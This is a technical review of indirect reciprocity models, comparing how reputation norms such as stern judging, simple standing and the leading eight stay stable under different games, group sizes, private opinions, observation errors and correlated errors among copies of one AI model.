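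In a population of discriminators with 2% errors, Staying keeps 96% of agents good, just as simple standing and stern judging do. By Sasaki and colleagues' formulas, discriminators outearn defectors under Staying if b is more than about 1.02 times c, compared with 1.06 times under the other two rules. A bad label under Staying lasts until the agent next meets a good recipient, so it does slightly more damage and agents have more reason to avoid it. The same persistence helps explain why L7 has the widest range of stability among the leading eight in Glynatsi and colleagues' calculations.

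Staying helps most when cooperation has yet to begin. Under the other four rules, discriminators can spread among defectors only above the 21% threshold. Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators ruin their reputations by refusing to help defectors. Under simple standing and stern judging, they keep their reputations but waste help on the half of the defectors who look good at any moment. Under Staying, defectors don't earn a good reputation by refusing to help one another. Only the 2% whom observers have mistakenly labelled good receive help, so the threshold falls to about 0.5%.

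That figure assumes that reputations settle much faster than strategies spread. When almost everyone is a defector, only about one recipient in fifty has a good label, so a discriminator needs around fifty turns as donor before observers first assess it. If agents change their strategies sooner, their initial labels may matter more than what they do.

Recovery is also slow under Staying, for the same reason. Suppose that all agents are discriminators but a fault in the record has left only 1% of them with good labels. Under simple standing or stern judging, more than half would be good again after an average of less than one turn each as donor, because a bad agent regains a good label by refusing a bad recipient. Under Staying, this would take about five turns each, because agents can recover only by helping good recipients, who are few at first. If the fault had marked everyone as bad, nobody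 could recover under Staying, because observers would never make another assessment.

Under Staying, observers also learn nothing from how donors treat bad recipients. An agent that helps every cheat it meets keeps its good reputation, so unconditional helpers lose only the payoff they give up by helping, about 0.04 in the running example. Staying therefore resists their spread no better than simple standing does. C gets no credit for refusing A, and if most of the agents C meets are bad, its label may reflect something it did many encounters ago.

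## Which rules stay stable across games, groups and populations

In the donation game, an agent can punish a bad partner through justified refusal and lose little by it. But agents also split work, wait for one another and contribute to common pools. In those settings, refusing a bad partner may hurt the agent that refuses, or others who did nothing wrong, so a norm that works in the donation game may fail.

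### Games in which refusing can be costly

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) studies games in which two players simultaneously decide whether to help. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent does best to refuse whatever the other does. The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player is donor and recipient at the same time. In a snowdrift game, an agent does best to refuse if the other helps and to help if the other refuses. For example, A and C may both need the same calculation checked, and each would rather do all the work than leave it undone. In a stag hunt, an agent does best to match the other, as when a joint job is worth little unless both contribute.

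The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the usual letters. (R is a payoff here, not the probability R(X,A) from the stability test.)

| Game | Both help (R) | Helps alone (S) | Refuses alone (T) | Both refuse (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, with b = 5 and c = 1 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Peña and colleagues considered only games in which mutual help gives the highest total payoff (2R > T + S). They let observers use both players' actions and both reputations, which allows 65,536 assessment rules and, with 16 action rules, 1,048,576 norms. For each kind of game, they drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs and counted how often each norm resisted invasion by the other 15 action rules. With both kinds of error at 2%, 1,024 norms were both cooperative and stable, and they were clearly separate from the rest.

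Under all of these norms, a good agent helps good partners and refuses bad ones. The norms are also consistent, meaning observers approve of exactly what the action rule prescribes, provided the partner follows it too. Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 (stern judging) are consistent. Simple standing is inconsistent because its action rule requires C to refuse A, but observers also approve if C helps. L8 is inconsistent because its action rule requires a bad agent to refuse another bad agent, but observers then condemn the agent for doing so.

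An action rule is contrite if an agent with a bad reputation makes amends by helping any partner. L1 and L2 have contrite action rules. L2 is therefore the only member of the leading eight that is both consistent and contrite.

### Why only consistent, contrite norms survive everywhere

Peña and colleagues proved that a norm must have this combination to be stable in all three kinds of game. The proof assumes no execution errors and very rare assessment errors. It starts from the 114,688 norms under which nearly everyone has a good reputation and helps, and removes those that some deviant strategy can invade.

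Agents that never help can spread if good agents help them, or if they can regain a good reputation by refusing to help good partners. A norm must prevent both, which leaves 12,800 norms, including all of the leading eight.

In stag hunts, agents that help everyone outearn discriminators if observers approve of helping a bad agent as well as refusing one. Suppose A has a bad reputation and helps C to restore it. C should refuse A, but C gets 3 by refusing and would get 5 by helping. If observers condemn C for helping A, C's next partner refuses to help C, and C gets 0 in that encounter because it helps the partner to restore C's own reputation. Over the two encounters, C then gets 5 if it helps A and 8 if it refuses. L1, L3, L4 and L7 approve of a good agent that helps a bad one, so they fail in every stag hunt. This step leaves 4,608 norms.

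The remaining invaders are discriminators that differ from the rest only when both players are bad. Suppose A and E are both bad and play the snowdrift game under stern judging. If A refuses, as the norm requires, it gets 0 and regains its good reputation, then gets 5 from its next partner. A contrite agent in A's place would help E and get 3. Observers would condemn it for helping, so its next partner would refuse it, but it would help that partner, get another 3 and regain its good reputation. Its total is 6 against A's 5, so contrite agents can invade. They can do so whenever 2S > R + P.

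The reverse invasion fails. When two bad agents meet in a population that follows L2, they help each other, get 5 each and regain their good reputations, so each gets 5 again in the next encounter. An agent that refused to help would get 6, stay bad and then get 3, for a total of 9 instead of 10. Refusing gives a lower total in all these games because 2R > T + S. Only 256 norms pass every step, and L2 is the simplest of them because its observers ignore what the partner did.

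The table shows in what share of each kind of game the leading eight are stable.

| Norm | Prisoner's dilemmas | Snowdrift games | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | All | All | None |
| L2, consistent standing | All | All | All |
| L3, simple standing | All | None | None |
| L4 | All | Two thirds | None |
| L5 | All | None | All |
| L6, stern judging | All | Two thirds | All |
| L7, staying | All | None | None |
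| L8, judging | All | None | All |

L3, L5, L7 and L8 fail in every snowdrift game because they assign a bad agent the same reputation whether it helps another bad agent or refuses to. A contrite agent therefore loses no reputation by helping, and it gets a payoff of 3 where the others get 0.

Simple standing's weakness in stag hunts is a practical concern, while stern judging's weakness in snowdrift games is mostly theoretical. With assessment errors at 2%, the formulas that Peña and colleagues derive give unconditional helpers an advantage of about 0.04 per encounter under simple standing in the stag hunt above. The contrite agents that invade stern judging in the snowdrift game gain only about 0.0004, because two bad agents rarely meet. In a small population, chance would outweigh that advantage.

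A population could also change norms with the game, such as using L3 in prisoner's dilemmas, L1 in snowdrift games and L5 in stag hunts, but everyone would then have to recognise the game and switch together. A population using L2 would not need to switch. Under L2, C loses its good reputation unless it refuses to help A, and A can restore its own reputation by helping anyone, even E.

A norm can be consistent and still seem unfair to most people. Under some of the 1,024 norms, an agent with a bad reputation must refuse to cooperate with anyone, and doing so restores its reputation. Peña and colleagues compare these norms to honor cultures. They are stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts and in two thirds of prisoner's dilemmas. In the donation game they fail if b is less than twice c, because an agent that never helps can then gain by alternating between good and bad standing.

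### Groups with one bad member

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces pairs with groups. Each member either contributes 1 to a pool or contributes nothing. The pool grows by a factor of m, and all members share it equally. In a group of three with m = 2, everyone gains 1 if all contribute. If one member contributes nothing, that member gains 4/3 and the other two gain 1/3 each.

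Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 norms for groups of three, with 2% errors of each kind. When m = 2, 656 cooperative norms are stable, but when m = 1.1, only 128 are. Those 128 also keep payoffs above 90% of the maximum, and they share a principle called "all good, help; one bad, halt". Any member should contribute when both partners are good. When exactly one partner is bad, a good member may withhold its contribution without losing its reputation. In groups of four, 2,048 norms based on the same principle do best.

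If members refused to contribute only when all their partners were bad, rare free riders would do better than cooperators. Each free rider would usually be grouped with good members, who would contribute, so it would get 4/3, more than the 1 that each member of a fully cooperative group gets. Groups with two bad members are so uncommon that stability hardly depends on how observers judge conduct in them.

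The sanction also harms innocent members. Suppose A is bad and B and C are good. By withholding its contribution, C saves 1 but gives up its own share of 2/3, so it gains 1/3. A and B each lose 2/3. Half the damage therefore falls on the innocent B, and in a group of four, two thirds would fall on innocent members. If B and C both withhold while A contributes to make amends, B and C get 2/3 each and A loses 1/3. If A contributes nothing either, everyone gets 0. B keeps its good reputation, so the harm to it ends with that encounter.

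Agents help less often in larger groups, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a bad label. When both kinds of error occur 2% of the time, agents help about 94% of the time in pairs and about 91% in groups of three. If agents in groups of ten withheld help whenever any partner had a bad label, and observers excused every such refusal, they would help about 72% of the time by the same calculation. In the model, good members can't exclude A and continue without it. A system that allowed this could sanction only A.

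### Tipping points

In the pairwise donation game, the share of agents with good reputations settles at one level under a given norm, wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues found that under 12 of their 128 norms, the share can instead settle at either of two levels, one where most agents have good reputations and one where almost none do.

Under the harshest of these norms, a good member keeps its reputation if at least one partner is good, and a bad member recovers only by contributing when both partners are good. Errors aside, everyone leaves the group with the label that most members had when they entered. The share of good members in the population therefore grows if it is above half and shrinks to almost nothing if it is below half. A temporary rise in errors can push the share below half, and reputations then stay low after errors return to normal.

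It helps if observers also excuse a good member for refusing two bad ones. Without execution errors, the equation that Wei and colleagues use then puts the tipping point at only about 5% good agents, even if observers wrongly mark agents bad 5% of the time and good 0.01% of the time. If both rates are 2%, there is no tipping point.

Wei and colleagues conclude that tipping points disappear unless false bad marks are much more common than false good ones. But they tested this on only one family of norms, and it isn't true of the harshest norm. When both errors occur 2% of the time, their equation gives that norm a tipping point at one half.

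### Populations in which agents choose how to judge

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, dropped two strong assumptions, a shared norm and a shared record. In their simulations of the donation game, each of the 50 agents assesses others privately and has its own action rule and assessment rule. All 2,080 distinct combinations of these rules up to third order can compete. Agents tend to copy the combinations of those who earn more and occasionally try a new one. Murase and Hilbe ran about 550 million simulations on a supercomputer.

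When any agent could meet any other, cooperation stayed below 20%. The norms L1, L2 and L7 could displace defectors, but unconditional helpers then replaced these norms, directly or through other norms, and defectors returned. Simple standing resists invasion once it is common, but it seldom spreads among defectors because too many of them have good reputations under this norm.

The outcome changed when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups. Agents played only within their own group and mostly copied its members, but occasionally copied an outsider. Almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates, usually under L1 or a close variant. A few groups of defectors survived, which stopped unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere. When only second-order norms were available, cooperation mostly stayed below 50%.

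L1 counts all help as good, which limits disputes. If C helps A, observers who disagree about A can still agree that C is good, whereas under stern judging they would disagree about C as well. Under L1, as under the rest of the leading eight, C can also refuse to help A without losing its good standing.

Networks restrict contact in another way, by letting agents learn about a recipient only from its neighbors. In simulations on random networks, all of the leading eight withstood unconditional defectors when information was plentiful and accurate. When neighbors witnessed few encounters, the first to fail were L3 to L6, the four norms that restore a bad agent's reputation when it refuses to help another bad agent. L7 and L8 held out longest, especially when agents copied only their neighbors, which slowed the spread of defectors. The ring that Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues simulated favored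 simple standing, but they didn't include these stricter third-order norms.

### How complicated a norm needs to be

L1 and L2 both require observers to know the donor's reputation, which stern judging ignores. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether extra information helps. They added the recipient's previous reputation to the usual three facts, which again gives 65,536 assessment rules, and let agents choose among 256 action rules.

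One measure of a rule's complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest logical formula for when a donor is judged good. Stern judging has a complexity of 4, because a donor is good if it helped and the recipient was good, or if it refused and the recipient was bad. The complexity is 1 for image scoring, 2 for simple standing, 3 for L1 and 7 for L2.

In simulations with 50 agents, a shared record, b = 5, c = 1 and 1% errors, stern judging led to help in more than 90% of encounters. No more complex rule did better. Simple standing, which had done well when agents had fewer action rules to choose from, no longer sustained cooperation. Only about 0.2% of all the rules exceeded 90%.

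Santos and colleagues found that the successful rules share a pattern for recipients whose label has stayed the same over two assessments. Donors become good by helping a recipient who has stayed good, and bad by refusing. A good donor stays good if it refuses a recipient who has stayed bad, and becomes bad if it helps.

Simplicity matters less for software than for people, since a program can check seven conditions as easily as four. Obtaining another label and making sure it is right takes more work than checking another condition.

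### Why the studies favor different norms

| Study | Interaction | Opinions | What competes | What does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peña and colleagues | Pairs, three kinds of game | Shared | Action rules, against one rare deviant at a time | L2 and 255 related norms |
| Wei and colleagues | Groups of three or four, common pool | Shared | Action rules, against one rare deviant at a time | "All good, help; one bad, halt" |
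| Murase and Hilbe | Pairs within separate groups, donation game | Private | Action rules and assessment rules together | L1 |
| Santos and colleagues | Pairs, donation game | Shared | Action rules, over many generations | Stern judging |

For pairs, much of the disagreement is about whether a good agent that helps a bad one should keep its reputation. L2, L5, L6 and L8 condemn the helper. These four are the members of the leading eight that fit Santos and colleagues' pattern, and the ones that resist unconditional helpers in Peña and colleagues' stag hunts. Both studies assume a shared record, so everyone agrees on who is bad, and condemning the helper keeps unconditional helpers out and does little harm. When opinions are private, condemning the helper spreads disagreements about A to anyone who helps A, and L1 has the advantage. Murase and Hilbe point to a model by Kessinger and colleagues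 that supports this explanation. Agents in that model also belonged to groups, but gossip gave each group a single opinion, and stern judging did best.

The studies also define success differently. Peña and colleagues count a norm as failing if a rare deviant gains any advantage, however small, which is why stern judging loses to L2. Santos and colleagues measure how much agents help over many generations in a small population, where a tiny advantage hardly matters. Murase and Hilbe also require a norm to spread when it is rare, which rules out simple standing even though it is stable once established.

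None of the four studies tested private opinions outside the donation game. L1 is the best candidate when opinions are private, but unconditional helpers can invade it in any stag hunt, even with a shared record. L2 resists unconditional helpers in stag hunts, but L1 and similar norms displaced L2 in Murase and Hilbe's simulations.

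## Errors in a record that everyone shares

Three of these four studies assume one record that everyone accepts, so agents never disagree about who is bad. The record can still be wrong, though. To see what each kind of mistake does, suppose that all agents are discriminators, the record follows stern judging and everyone starts out good.

### From the mistake to recovery

An execution error occurs when, for example, B agrees to check a calculation for D but runs out of computing time. The record correctly marks B bad. As before, agents that refuse B stay good, and B can recover on its next turn as donor. Half the time, that turn comes before B needs anything, so B loses nothing from the bad label. On average, B misses one check, worth 5.

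An assessment error can do the same to an agent that made no mistake. For example, B checks D's calculation, but the record marks B bad. The opposite error protects cheats. If A refuses B and the record marks A good, A receives on average one extra check that it did not earn.

A perception error that makes a refusal look like help also protects A when it refuses B. But it harms C when C refuses A, a known cheat, because the record then shows C helping a bad recipient. Stern judging then labels C bad, while simple standing does not, since it approves of either action toward a bad recipient. The formulas in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* give 98% good agents under simple standing and 96% under stern judging if half of all refusals look like help and 2% of labels are wrong.

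In all these cases the wrong label stays with one agent, because donors and observers consult the same record. If they held different opinions, one mistake could spread further.

The table uses Kim and Murase's formulas to show how each error affects stern judging when that error occurs 10% of the time and the other two are negligible.

| Error | Agents with a good label | Requests for help that succeed | b/c must exceed |
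|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 91% | 82% | 1.11 |
| Assessment | 90% | 90% | 1.25 |
| Perception (refusal seen as help) | Nearly all | Nearly all | 1.11 |

Misread refusals mainly affect an agent that is deciding whether to cheat. They hardly affect a population that follows the norm, because it has few refusals to misread.

### The condition for stern judging

Glynatsi and colleagues combine the three errors in one condition, where μ is the chance of an assessment error, ε is the chance that a refusal is seen as help, and μe is the chance that intended help fails. They derive it by calculating how much a donor improves its chance of a good label by trying to help a good recipient instead of refusing.

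- With assessment errors alone, a helper gets a good label with chance 1 − μ and a refuser with chance μ. The difference is 1 − 2μ.
- A share ε of refusals pass for help and do as well as help would. Only the rest put the refuser at a disadvantage, so the difference shrinks to (1 − ε)(1 − 2μ).
- A share μe of attempts to help fail and do no better than refusals. The difference shrinks again, to (1 − μe)(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ).

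Execution errors also change the payoffs. A good label now brings (1 − μe)b on average, because other agents' help sometimes fails too, and trying to help costs (1 − μe)c on average. Helping is the better choice if

(1 − μe)(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ) × (1 − μe)b > (1 − μe)c.

Dividing both sides by (1 − μe)c and rearranging gives

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μe)(1 − 2μ)].

The other half of the stability test, that donors do better by refusing bad recipients, holds whenever labels are more often right than wrong.

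If μ and μe are both 0.02, the last two factors multiply to 0.9408. Then b/c must exceed 1.06 when observers catch every refusal and 1.18 when they miss 10%, which are the thresholds given earlier. When they miss half, b/c must exceed 2.13.

Assessment errors count double because they both demote helpers and promote refusers. At a rate of 50%, the label is random, and no benefit is large enough to make helping worthwhile. At the b/c of 1.25 that Glynatsi and colleagues use in their numerical tests, stern judging can withstand rates of up to 20% for execution errors or misread refusals, but only up to 10% for assessment errors, if each type occurs alone. Perception errors would also count double if observers mistook help for refusal as often as the reverse. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that such errors act much like assessment errors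 when nearly everyone is good.

A norm can become unstable with little visible change in agents' labels. With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors of the other two kinds, stern judging stays stable until observers mistake about 79% of refusals for help. At that point, 90% of agents in a population that still follows the norm have good labels, compared with 96% when observers catch every refusal. An operator who tracked only the labels would see a modest decline just before cheating became advantageous. To detect the problem in time, the operator would have to stage some refusals and count how many the observers catch.

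### The rest of the leading eight

For the six norms other than stern judging and simple standing, which share a threshold, Glynatsi and colleagues calculate how much a good label is worth once errors have produced some bad agents. The table uses their formulas with μ = μe = 0.02.

| Norm | b/c must exceed, if 10% of refusals pass for help | If 50% pass for help |
|---|---|---|
| L7, staying | 1.14 | 2.06 |
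| L8, judging | 1.14 | 2.07 |
| L4 | 1.18 | 2.10 |
| L3, simple standing, and L6, stern judging | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| L1, standing | 1.19 | 2.16 |
| L5 | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| L2, consistent standing | 1.19 | 2.25 |

L7 and L8 do best because bad labels last longer under them. L5 and L2 do worst because they make a good label less of an advantage. Under these two, a good agent must refuse to help bad recipients and loses its label if the refusal looks like help, while a bad agent in the same position doesn't face that risk.

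These differences are small. When half of all refusals are mistaken for help, moving from the worst norm to the best lowers the threshold by about 0.2. Detecting 90% of refusals instead of half lowers it by at least about 0.9 under every norm.

### Actions that nobody sees

The record can also be incomplete. Kim and Murase compare two kinds of gap that look alike but have different effects.

In one, observers see a donor's action only with probability q, and otherwise the donor keeps its old label. The stability condition did not change in the earlier example, where observers saw half the actions, and it does not change for any other value of q.

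1. When observers see every action, a label lasts for one turn as recipient on average, so a good one is worth b.
2. If they see only a share q, the next action goes unseen with probability 1 − q and the label lasts for another such interval. The expected number of turns as recipient, W, satisfies W = 1 + (1 − q)W, so W = 1/q.
3. A good label is then worth b/q more than a bad one.
4. An action affects the label only if someone sees it, which happens with probability q.
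5. The expected gain from helping a good recipient is q × b/q = b, the same as before.

The share of good agents does not change either. An agent's label follows the usual rule with probability q and otherwise stays the same, so gains and losses of good labels slow down equally. Kim and Murase prove that these effects also cancel under third-order norms.

However, averages don't show how much a mislabeled agent loses. When observers see one action in ten, they make a tenth as many mistakes, but an agent wrongly labeled bad keeps the label ten times as long and loses 50 instead of 5.

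The argument also requires agents to stay long enough for their labels to matter, as Kim and Murase point out. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of leaving after every turn as donor. With b = 5, the expected gain from helping is then about 4.8 if observers see every action, 3.3 if they see one in ten and 0.8 if they see one in a hundred. Helping has a cost of 1, so in the last case an agent does better by cheating. The same could easily be true of AI agents that an operator starts for a single job and then shuts down.

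### Recipients whose reputation is unknown

The other gap is a missing label for the recipient. The donor and the observers can look up this label with probability q, and otherwise they treat it as unknown. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) tested all 512 combinations of 8 action rules and 64 assessment rules under these conditions. Cooperation was stable under only three norms, which extend simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Under all three, donors help unknown recipients and get a good label for it, or a bad one if they refuse.

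An agent whose label is unknown thus receives help whether it is good or bad. A good label helps an agent only when others can look it up, so the label's expected benefit is qb. Cooperation therefore requires qb > c, the same limit that Nowak and Sigmund derived for image scoring. Nothing offsets the loss this time, because observers still judge every action and labels last no longer than before.

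| What is missing | Value of a good label | Chance that an action affects the label | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 100% | b > c |
| Half of the actions | 10 | 50% | b > c |
| Half of the recipients' labels | 2.5 | 100% | b > 2c |

A system that misses an action therefore does better to keep the agent's old label than to reset it to unknown, if agents stay long enough. Kim and Murase also find that costly punishment can make up for some unknown labels.

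One surprising benefit of unknown labels is that they keep far more agents good under shunning. Shunning labels C bad for refusing A, and with 2% errors this leaves only 34% of agents good. If half of all labels are unknown, C often meets bad agents without knowing it, helps them and stays good. The same calculation as before then gives 93% good agents, but b must exceed about 2.1 times c.

So far, either both the donor and the observer have known the recipient's label or neither has. Nakamura and Masuda also let each look it up separately, which makes justified refusals harder to recognise. C may know that A is bad and refuse, while the observer finds no label for A and condemns C for refusing an unknown recipient. If observers can look up half of all labels, they condemn half of all justified refusals for this reason. Under some norms, observers avoid this mistake by approving of any action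 toward an unknown recipient. Nakamura and Masuda call these norms trustful and find them relatively efficient, but three of the four stricter norms sustain cooperation with less information. Under trustful norms, A's refusal of B also goes unpunished whenever the observer cannot find B's label.

### Errors that copies of one model share

All these formulas assume that errors are independent, so a mistake about B today doesn't make a mistake about D, or about B tomorrow, more likely. Of the formulas' assumptions, this is the most doubtful when the agents and observers are copies of one AI model.

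An operator might try to reduce errors by having three observers vote. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models shared errors with a single number ρ, the chance that all the agents are right or wrong together. If ρ is one half, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

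Measurements suggest that ρ can be high. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), language models read the opening of a cooperative card game and inferred which hint convention each player used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11% of the players it had evidence about. Three copies all misread the same player 9% of the time, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of the three would therefore be wrong at least 9% of the time, compared with under 4% for independent observers. Teams of different models did only slightly better, at 7.5%, and giving Opus far more time to reason did not make it more accurate. Judging whether an agent helped may be easier than inferring a convention. But if observers mislabelled agents at these rates, and nothing else went wrong, b/c would have to exceed about 1.30 with one observer, at least 1.22 with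 three copies and about 1.08 with three independent observers.

Execution errors can coincide too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further difference.

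An observer may also make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging. If A checks B's calculation badly and the observer misses the same error, the observer will record that A helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in models used to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked wrong answers correct when it agreed with them. Using a different model as the observer only partly solves the problem, because different models also share errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

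Errors that repeat do more damage than independent errors at the same average rate. If observers wrongly mark B bad 2% of the time, independently, the chance of three mistakes in a row is 1 in 125,000. But if they keep making the same mistake because they misread how B reports its work, B may never recover. Likewise, observers may miss 10% of refusals overall but miss one kind every time. Agents that happen to refuse in that way will prosper, and others will copy them, even though the average rate is well within the limit for stern judging.

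A shared fault can also mark the whole population bad at once, for instance if a change in the log format makes every completed check look like a refusal. Independent errors would practically never do this in a large population. Assuming 2% execution and assessment errors, half the agents would be good again within one turn each as donor under stern judging, but only after about four turns each under L7. For copies of one model, fast recovery may matter more than L7's slightly lower threshold.

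Binary labels make these problems harder to detect because a label based on one doubtful observation looks the same as one based on twenty clear ones. Glynatsi and colleagues did not use finer scores because such scores make the mathematics much harder, but *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* examines them.

The remaining assumption is that everyone accepts the record. Copies of one model may have an advantage here, because observers that make the same mistakes still agree with one another. Under stern judging, a donor that refuses to help an agent wrongly labelled as bad keeps its good reputation as long as everyone shares that label.

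## What happens when observers disagree

Without a shared record, one misread action can start a chain of disagreements. Suppose A refuses B, but a fifth agent, E, misreads the exchange and records that A helped. D now considers A bad and E considers A good. When C later refuses A, D sees a justified refusal and keeps its good opinion of C. E, which still considers A good, sees an unjustified refusal and marks C bad. Neither observer has made a new mistake, but E's misreading of A has led them to disagree about C as well.

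Whether the disagreement spreads further depends on the assessment rule. Suppose D helps C. Under stern judging, E marks D bad for helping an agent that E considers bad. Agents who share D's opinion of C mark D good, so the population now disagrees about A, C and D. Under simple standing, E marks D good, because that rule labels all help good. Refusals spread disagreement under both rules, but help spreads it only under stern judging, and help is far more common than refusal in a cooperative population.

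Disagreements can also begin without any mistake. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that agents may have seen different interactions.

### When opinions are independent

The damage is simplest to calculate if we treat opinions as independent, so that knowing C's opinion of A doesn't help predict D's. This fits a population in which only one randomly chosen agent observes each action. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, and let h be the chance that one agent considers another good.

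Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor when both have the same opinion of the recipient. If both consider the recipient good, which has a chance of h², the donor helps and the observer approves. If both consider the recipient bad, which has a chance of (1 − h)², the donor refuses and the observer approves again. If their opinions differ, the observer disapproves whatever the donor does. The share of good opinions therefore settles where

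h = h² + (1 − h)².

This rearranges to (2h − 1)(h − 1) = 0, so h is either one half or 1. The state in which all opinions are good, h = 1, does not last. If a small share x of opinions is bad, the next share is 2x(1 − x), almost twice as large, because a bad opinion of the recipient leads to disapproval whether the donor or the observer holds it. Starting from 1%, the share of bad opinions grows to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 36%, 46% and then 50% as agents update all their opinions eight times, and it stays at 50%. Assessment errors don't change this, because reversing a random selection of opinions that are half good and half bad leaves them half good and half bad.

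Under simple standing, an observer disapproves only when the donor refuses someone the observer considers good, which has a chance of h(1 − h). With assessment errors at rate μ, the share settles where

h = (1 − μ) − (1 − 2μ)h(1 − h).

At an error rate of 2%, h is 87.5%. Under image scoring, the observer ignores the recipient, so h = (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h), which gives h = 1/2 at any error rate μ above zero. A shared record would give the same figure, so disagreement between observers doesn't make image scoring any worse. The earlier figure of 34% differs because it also allowed for failed attempts to help.

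The next table shows what a single agent among discriminators earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient. Here b = 5, c = 1, and the only errors are assessment errors, at a rate of 2%.

| Assessment rule | Good opinions | Payoff of a discriminator | Payoff if it helps everyone | Payoff if it helps no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Simple standing | 87.5% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
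| Image scoring | 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Under stern judging, a cheat is now as likely to have a good reputation as anyone else, so it receives as much help as the discriminators without giving up anything to help others. Under the other two rules, unconditional helpers do best.

### Why discriminating stops paying

The discriminator's payoff lies between those of the two unconditional strategies in every row of the table, as it does for all such rules. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. C's reputation depends on D's opinion of A, and C's own opinion of A contains no information about D's. To D, C seems to help at random. C therefore does best to help everyone if helping improves its reputation enough on average, and to help no one otherwise. Generous scoring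 is only a weak exception, because every strategy earns the same against it.

Murase and Hilbe also work out how much agreement a norm needs. Let h_G be the chance that an observer considers the recipient good when the donor does, and h_B the chance that the observer considers the recipient good when the donor considers it bad. Let Δ_G be the improvement in a donor's chance of a good label if it helps, instead of refusing, a recipient that the observer considers good. Δ_B is the same improvement when the observer considers the recipient bad. Their conditions then become:

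- Helping a recipient that the donor considers good pays if [h_G·Δ_G + (1 − h_G)·Δ_B]b > c.
- Refusing a recipient that the donor considers bad pays if [h_B·Δ_G + (1 − h_B)·Δ_B]b < c.

With a shared record, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0, which gives the two-part test that Glynatsi and colleagues derived. With independent opinions, h_G and h_B both equal h, so the two left-hand sides are identical and cannot lie on opposite sides of c. First-order rules fail in the same way because they ignore the recipient. Here the observers do consider the recipient, but the donor cannot predict what they will conclude.

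### When everyone watches the same action

Assuming that observers' opinions are independent is extreme, because agents who watch the same action will tend to form matching opinions of the donor. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) analyzed a large population of discriminators in which everyone watches every action but judges it separately, with separate assessment errors. They calculated each agent's "goodness", the share of the population that considers it good, and checked the results in simulations with 500 agents and error rates of 10%.

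Under stern judging, the average approval rate is still one half, as Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki derived in 2013. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki later showed that this holds for each agent separately, so about half the population approves of any given agent. Observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about the donor. If 90% of observers consider A good and C helps A, those 90% approve of C and the other 10% disapprove, apart from new errors. If C refuses, the proportions are reversed. Each judgment also adds errors, which at a 2% rate bring the split 4% closer to even. If everyone agreed at the start, the typical majority would shrink to 75% after each agent had been the donor about 17 times. Watching the same action therefore slows the decline in agreement but doesn't prevent it.

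Simple standing does much better than the independent approximation suggests. When a donor helps, all observers approve whatever they think of the recipient, apart from fresh errors, so each act of help wipes out earlier disagreements about the donor. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) derives formulas for small errors. At a 2% error rate, they give 96% good opinions, compared with 87.5% under the independent approximation. About 98% of agents have the approval of nearly everyone.

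Almost nobody approves of the other 2%, who are mostly agents that acted on an honest mistake. If C alone has wrongly marked B bad and refuses to help B, everyone else sees an unprovoked refusal and condemns C. Because they all condemn C, they also agree that the next donor may refuse C, so the condemnation stops with C. With independent opinions, the next refusal would probably look wrongful to whoever saw it.

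A designer could therefore help agents that use simple standing by letting them all see the same log of actions, even if each still reached its own verdict, but a shared log would not be enough for agents that use stern judging.

### How stable simple standing is

In the 2023 work, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 second-order assessment rules against one another, including judging everyone good and judging everyone bad. They assumed that all agents were discriminators and made no execution errors. Only simple standing, shunning and judging everyone bad could be evolutionarily stable. Shunning was stable only in a narrow range and produced almost no help. Stern judging was never stable, however small the error rate, because agents that judged everyone bad could always invade.

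Simple standing also has a weakness. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* shows that when errors are rare, the norm resists both unconditional helpers and defectors only if b is between one and two times c. The upper limit follows from the conditions above. When C considers A bad, it is about equally likely that nearly everyone agrees or that C has made a mistake, so h_B is about one half. Since Δ_B is zero under simple standing, refusing is better for C than helping only if b/2 is less than c.

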